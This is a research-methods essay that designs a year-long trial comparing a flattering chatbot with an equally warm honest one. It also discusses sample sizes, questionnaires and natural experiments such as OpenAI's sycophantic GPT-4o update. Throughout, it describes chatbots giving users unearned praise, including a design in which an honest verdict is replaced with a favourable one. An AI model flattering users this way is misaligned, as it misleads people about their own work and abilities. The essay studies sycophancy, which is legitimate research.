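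## What measurements over time would settle the question?

A year-long trial could test all three predictions about praise: that people set a higher standard for themselves, come to believe the praise, and expect more of others. Participants would use one of two equally warm chatbots, only one of which praises people more than they deserve, and then lose access to it. The trial would need about 1,060 recruits per group, mostly to allow for dropouts. Surveys and studies of sudden changes to ChatGPT could answer parts of the question more cheaply, but no published study seems to have examined how those changes affected users' views of themselves.

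### Two equally warm chatbots

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to this design. Its affirming and neutral chatbots had the same instructions on tone, but people still found the affirming one much more understanding, so they may have reacted to feeling cared for rather than to being told they were right.

Suppose Nadia, the writer in the earlier example, shares a story that her writing group would rate 6 out of 10. In the proposed trial, both chatbots would show interest in the story and be kind about her worries. The honest one would tell her that the dialogue is lively but the ending is rushed, while the flattering one would call the story extraordinary. If the story were extraordinary, both would say so, and the trial's two groups would therefore differ only in how much unearned praise they received.

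One way to build the two chatbots is to have the model first write an honest assessment that the user doesn't see. The honest chatbot passes it on kindly, and the flattering one replaces any unfavourable verdict with a favourable one. Quarrels are harder to assess because they have no agreed right answer. In those cases, the honest chatbot could mention what it can't know, such as the other person's side of the story.

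*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot either adapted to users' opinions or kept a balanced view and, independently, used either a complimentary or a neutral tone. The complimentary tone included praise. For example, the chatbot told a user who worried about the safety of self-driving cars that this showed they were a responsible consumer. The proposed trial would need a narrower kind of warmth, with interest and kindness but no compliments.

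The amount of flattery also matters. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector, an adjustable change to a model's internal activity, to vary how strongly the chatbot's replies encouraged a personal relationship. People became most attached to chatbots set to a moderate level and liked those set to the highest level less.

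Validation may work similarly. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had about 1,000 people rate replies at five levels of validation, from critical to effusive. Trust in the AI and its perceived competence rose and then fell as validation increased. An absurdly effusive chatbot might therefore have little effect, and the trial would wrongly suggest that flattery is harmless. A better trial would use about as much flattery as popular chatbots do.

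Kirk and colleagues' results also show why the trial should be long. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points, but people had become sadder about conversations ending. A single-session trial would have overstated the chatbot's lasting appeal and missed the growing attachment.

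### A group without AI, and a month without the chatbot

A third group without a chatbot would show whether flattery makes people worse off or honesty makes them better off. Unlike the group without a chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, this group would have to answer every survey. Zhao and colleagues recruited people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. At that rate, keeping people away from AI for a year would cost $2,080 per person, or about $2.2 million for a group of 1,060.

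It would be more realistic to ask this group not to discuss personal matters or their own creative work with any AI, but to let them use it for things like spreadsheets and recipes. They would still receive some praise, which would make the differences between the groups look smaller than they are.

At the end of the year, the researchers would block both chatbots for a month. Since both groups would lose a friendly chatbot, any new difference between them would probably come from the earlier flattery. Losing the chatbot would be like looking in the mirror after months of using a beauty filter.

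A diary could show what people miss when they stop using chatbots. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a study in which ten people gave up chatbots for four days and opened a diary whenever they felt the urge to use a chatbot. They made 200 entries, or about five per person per day. In the proposed trial, such entries could show whether Nadia wants help with a sentence or wants to hear that it is good.

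The researchers should also question people a few weeks after the month ends. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had given up AI for two weeks felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the comparison group, but only at the follow-up two weeks later.

### What each prediction implies

Researchers would ask people to rate their actual and ideal selves separately, as Javornik and colleagues did with virtual make-up. The questions should cover whatever the chatbot praises, such as their writing, patience or judgement.

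To find out whether people overrate themselves, the researchers need something to compare those self-ratings with. Friends could rate the same qualities without knowing which chatbot the person had. But friends can be too generous, so the trial should also include tests, such as stories that experienced editors grade without knowing who wrote them.

A person would also give each participant deserved criticism at the start and after six and twelve months. The researchers would record how participants felt, whether they thought the critic was fair, and whether they improved their work.

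Satisfaction with other people is harder to interpret, because either higher expectations or bad advice from the chatbot could lower it. To tell these apart, the researchers could show people the same messages from an imaginary friend at the start and end of the year. If people rate the messages as less supportive the second time, their standards have risen.

The table shows what each prediction implies for the flattering group compared with the honest one.

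| Measurement | People raise their own standards | People believe the praise | People expect more of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| rating of their actual self | same | higher | same |
| rating of their ideal self | higher | same | same |
| accuracy compared with friends' ratings and tests | same | they overrate themselves more | same |
| reaction to deserved criticism | they accept it but feel worse | they dispute it or are more surprised | they find the critic colder |
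| the same message from a friend | equally supportive | equally supportive | less supportive |
| after losing the chatbot | the ideal stays high | self-ratings fall as other opinions sink in | other people gradually seem kinder again |

More than one prediction could be true, and separate ratings of the actual and ideal selves would show this even if the gap between them stayed the same.

Conversation logs would show how often people used the chatbot and how much unearned praise they received. Self-reports aren't enough, because they didn't match the usage records in Zhao and colleagues' trial. But the main comparison should still be between the whole randomly assigned groups. Insecure people may fish for compliments, so comparing people who got a lot of praise with people who got little could make existing insecurity look like an effect of the praise.

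### Are the existing questionnaires good enough?

Before the trial, the researchers would have to check that their chatbots differ in flattery but not in warmth. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* has eight items that measure uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Readers of sample conversations rated a flattering chatbot much higher than a challenging one (d = 2.32 in one study). But the total score counts enthusiasm as sycophancy, and readers tended to rate enthusiastic chatbots as more empathetic (a correlation of 0.45). The two chatbots in the trial should therefore differ on agreement and flattery but score the same on excitement and empathy.

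The scale also doesn't measure whether the praise is deserved. A chatbot that supports a user who is right gets a higher sycophancy score than one that questions them, so the raters would need to compare each reply with the honest assessment.

AI models can apply the scale to thousands of conversations, but they may be poor judges of warmth. Human readers gave the flattering chatbot 3.93 out of 5 for excitement and the challenging one 3.51. GPT-4 rated a larger set of the same kind of conversations and gave them 4.92 and 2.76. AI raters could mistake agreement for enthusiasm and find a difference in warmth that users wouldn't notice, so human raters should do this check.

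Yu and Rau's questionnaire includes statements such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective." Their participants read replies to written scenarios. The questionnaire may work less well for people's own conversations, because participants in earlier experiments tended to consider affirming chatbots unbiased. A low score could mean either that the chatbot was honest or that the person didn't recognize its flattery.

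Questionnaires on dependence have a different problem, which is that they can miss people who consider themselves dependent. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who considered themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the items on existing dependence scales. For example, they typically gave the lowest possible answer when asked whether losing access to chatbots would be unbearable, and so did the other participants.

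These 74 people typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but session length didn't set them apart. The researchers also asked how 15 design features affected people's use, and only validation clearly distinguished the two groups. They had decided to report only large differences, though, so other features may matter too.

The scales could still be right despite the mismatch. Many of these young adults described relying on AI for schoolwork, decisions or quick answers, and only five of the 74 used it for companionship. They may have been dependent in the everyday sense without being emotionally dependent. The trial should measure both, by asking how upset people are when the chatbot is unavailable and by testing how well they manage without it.

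Behaviour can supplement the questionnaires. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, people could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. Those who did were much sadder about the conversations ending than those who didn't (65.6 vs. 35.9 out of 100). Some were probably just being polite, since people also said goodbye after a single session, but the odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month.

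Kirk and colleagues also reported that 23 percent of people showed signs of forming a dependency, because they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. But about 25 percent would fit that description if wanting and liking each drifted up or down at random. The comparison between chatbots is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern.

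### How many people would the trial need?

The answer depends mainly on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the standard formula for comparing the final scores of two groups. With scores in standard deviations, it is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

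The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For d = 0.20, the size of the difference in social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the formula gives 15.7 / 0.04, or about 392 people per group. Halving the effect to 0.10 quadruples the number to about 1,570.

Each group needs 392 people who complete the final survey. Only 37 percent of the Character.AI users in the study by Zhang and colleagues returned after about a year. With the same dropout rate, researchers would need to recruit about 1,060 people per group (392 / 0.37).

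Questioning everyone at the start reduces the number of participants needed. Much of the variation in final scores comes from differences in where people started, and adjusting for starting scores can remove some of it. If starting and final scores have a correlation of r, the required number of participants is multiplied by 1 − r². Walters and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.50 in 20 medical trials, which would reduce the number by 25 percent. A correlation of 0.70 would reduce it by about half, but correlations tend to weaken as the time between questionnaires grows.

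| Effect to detect | Analysis | People per group at the end | Recruits per group if 37% remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | final scores only | 392 | 1,060 |
| 0.20 | adjusted, correlation 0.50 | 294 | 795 |
| 0.20 | adjusted, correlation 0.70 | 200 | 540 |
| 0.10 | final scores only | 1,570 | 4,240 |
| 0.10 | adjusted, correlation 0.50 | 1,180 | 3,180 |
| 0.10 | adjusted, correlation 0.70 | 800 | 2,160 |

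Subtracting each person's starting score from their final score uses the same information less efficiently. It multiplies the original number of participants by 2 − 2r, so at a correlation of 0.50 the number stays the same.

Testing three predictions would probably cancel out the reduction in sample size from adjusting for starting scores, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. A simple correction is to test each prediction at a third of the usual significance level, about 1.7 percent, which raises the required number from 392 to about 523. Adjusting for starting scores with a correlation of 0.50 brings it back to 392. So 1,060 recruits per group, or about 3,200 in total, is a reasonable target for detecting effects of 0.20.

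The average could still hide opposite effects, like those of inflated praise on insecure and confident children. If flattery lowered an outcome by 0.20 for the less confident half of adults and raised it by 0.20 for the rest, the two effects would differ by 0.40. Comparing effects between halves of the sample doubles the margin of error, so a trial of this size could just about detect that difference.

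Recruiting more people makes up for the precision lost when participants drop out, but not for the bias. If people who see through the flattery got annoyed and quit, the flattery would look more persuasive than it is. The researchers could reduce this bias by paying people to answer the final survey even if they have stopped using the chatbot.

### Following changes within each person

Researchers can also follow people without assigning them to anything. With three or more rounds of questions, they can separate changes in each person from lasting differences between people by using a random intercept cross-lagged panel model. It treats each score as the person's own average plus a deviation from it:

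filter use in this round = her usual filter use + deviation

anxiety in this round = her usual anxiety + deviation

The model then uses only the deviations to predict what happens next:

next anxiety deviation = a × this anxiety deviation + b × this filter-use deviation + everything else

Here b shows whether a woman who uses filters more than she usually does is more anxious than usual in the next round. In the earlier invented example, the two-round model gave a misleading path of 0.33. Here the women's lasting insecurity would be part of their averages, and the deviations would contain only chance variation, so b would be zero.

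*Longitudinal Associations Between Adolescents’ mHealth App Use, Body Dissatisfaction, and Physical Self-Worth* (Gulec, Muzik and colleagues, 2025) used this model with 2,500 Czech adolescents aged 11 to 16, who were questioned three times, six months apart. The study covered apps that track exercise, weight and food, not beauty filters. When adolescents used the apps more than they usually did, they were no more or less dissatisfied with their bodies six months later.

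Girls who used the apps more than usual became prouder of their physical abilities over the first six months (0.20, p = 0.04). The result for the next six months was not statistically significant (0.16, p = 0.07). Gulec and colleagues suggest that the end of pandemic restrictions may explain the change. But the effect may not have changed, since the two estimates are almost the same and their p-values fall on either side of the 0.05 threshold.

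Gulec and colleagues' claim that this kind of research allows a causal interpretation is too strong. A girl who joins a football team might start tracking her exercise and also become prouder of what her body can do. The model controls for her lasting traits, but not for changes in her life such as joining the team. Dropout is also a problem, as 66 percent of the adolescents took part in the second round and only 44 percent in the third.

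Six months between rounds is also too long to catch an effect that lasts an afternoon. Zhao and colleagues asked people about their social lives almost every day, and the difference in social interactions between the two groups grew over time. Surveys only at the start and end would have missed that gradual growth.

Asking people to rate themselves each day could help explain why a brief chat with an affirming chatbot raised their opinion of themselves but three weeks of chats did not. If their ratings rise on evenings after unusually generous praise but return to normal the next day, they believe the praise only briefly. If their morning ratings rise slightly from one day to the next, the belief is building up.

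Most people would tire of answering questions every day for a year. The researchers could instead ask the questions daily for one week every two months, which would produce 42 reports per person, and add extra weeks just before and after they block the chatbots. Rating themselves so often might itself make people think about their standards, much as paying close attention to their faces seemed to affect women in the make-up experiments. The researchers could check this by giving the daily questions to a random half of each group.

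### Natural experiments with chatbots

When a company changes a chatbot for millions of people at once, researchers can compare users before and after without assigning anyone to a flattering chatbot. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was such a change, but OpenAI began withdrawing it within days, probably too soon for it to affect anyone's ideals or friendships. Researchers would also have needed to be surveying ChatGPT users already, because they couldn't have known the update would be sycophantic.

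The later replacement of GPT-4o lasted longer. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that it lacked the old model's personality and had forgotten their rapport, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). OpenAI then brought GPT-4o back for paying users. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that developers were due to lose access in February.

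A researcher could compare how paying and non-paying users changed in the autumn of 2025, when only paying users could still use GPT-4o. If satisfaction with friends rose by 0.3 points among people who lost the model and by 0.1 among those who kept it, the estimated effect of losing it would be 0.2 points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful because people who pay to keep a chatbot are probably more attached to it.

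A more serious problem is that the switch may not have changed affirmation much. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 affirmed users at similar rates in the same conversations. Users complained mostly about a loss of warmth and familiarity. The switch may therefore be a better test of the effects of losing a familiar companion than of ending flattery.

The studies of these changes don't measure how users see themselves. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compares opinions of the AI in Reddit posts from before and after new models came out. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tests the models rather than their users, and its authors knew of no published study that had measured the claims behind the campaign to keep GPT-4o.

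It is also hard to follow individuals through Reddit posts. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about therapy and emotional attachment increased sharply after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But 2,052 users wrote the 2,253 posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist. Most wrote only one, so their posts can't show how they changed.

AI companies could do this research much more easily by extending tests like the one OpenAI ran before releasing the April 2025 update. A company could choose users at random, keep them on the new version for a few months, and ask how they rate themselves and their friends. That would give it a large trial at little extra cost.

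### Natural experiments with filters

*Filtered femininity* (Hurme, 2026) reports that Meta stopped supporting user-made filters on Instagram and Facebook in early 2025. To test whether people become more satisfied with their looks when filters disappear, researchers could compare people who had used these filters a lot with people who hadn't, before and after the change. However, Hurme adds that the removal shifted beauty-filter culture to TikTok. If heavy users switched apps, their satisfaction might stay the same even if filters were harmful.

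An age limit would allow a better comparison. People just below and just above the limit are almost the same age, so a sudden jump in satisfaction there is unlikely to come from being slightly older. Australia has barred under-16s from several major platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat, since December 2025. But the ban removes far more than filters, and a 15-year-old might feel better because of less bullying or more sleep. A limit on beauty filters alone would be more informative, as long as teenagers didn't lie about their age.

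### Is it ethical to assign people to flattery?

A year of undeserved praise could lead someone to lose a friendship or a job, so the researchers would need a good reason to expose people to it. They could avoid adding to the flattery people already get by giving one group an ordinary chatbot, kept unchanged throughout the trial, and the other a more honest version.

Researchers should tell participants, before they agree to take part, that their chatbot may praise them more than they deserve. This would probably not spoil the results, because in the experiment with warning banners, telling people about flattery had little effect on how right they felt.

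Kirk and colleagues obtained ethical approval and informed consent and monitored participants throughout. Researchers testing flattery would also need to keep the chatbot honest about health, money and danger, and exclude people with a history of psychosis. At the end, they should tell all participants which chatbot they had and give them the honest assessments of their work.

These precautions mean that the trial couldn't measure how often flattery contributes to delusions. It would be too small for that anyway. If flattery caused delusions in 3 out of 10,000 users, a group of 1,060 would contain an average of 0.3 cases.

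Assigning minors to a flattering chatbot would be hard to justify, especially as inflated praise may be worst for insecure children. Researchers could instead offer a more honest chatbot to a random half of the teenagers who already use a flattering one, or follow these teenagers without changing anything. Gulec and colleagues' surveys are a good model for consent. Parents could read the questions before agreeing, the adolescents then decided for themselves whether to take part, and parents couldn't see their answers. Conversation logs expose more private information than survey answers, so software on the teenager's phone could count how often the chatbot praised them and send the researchers only the totals.
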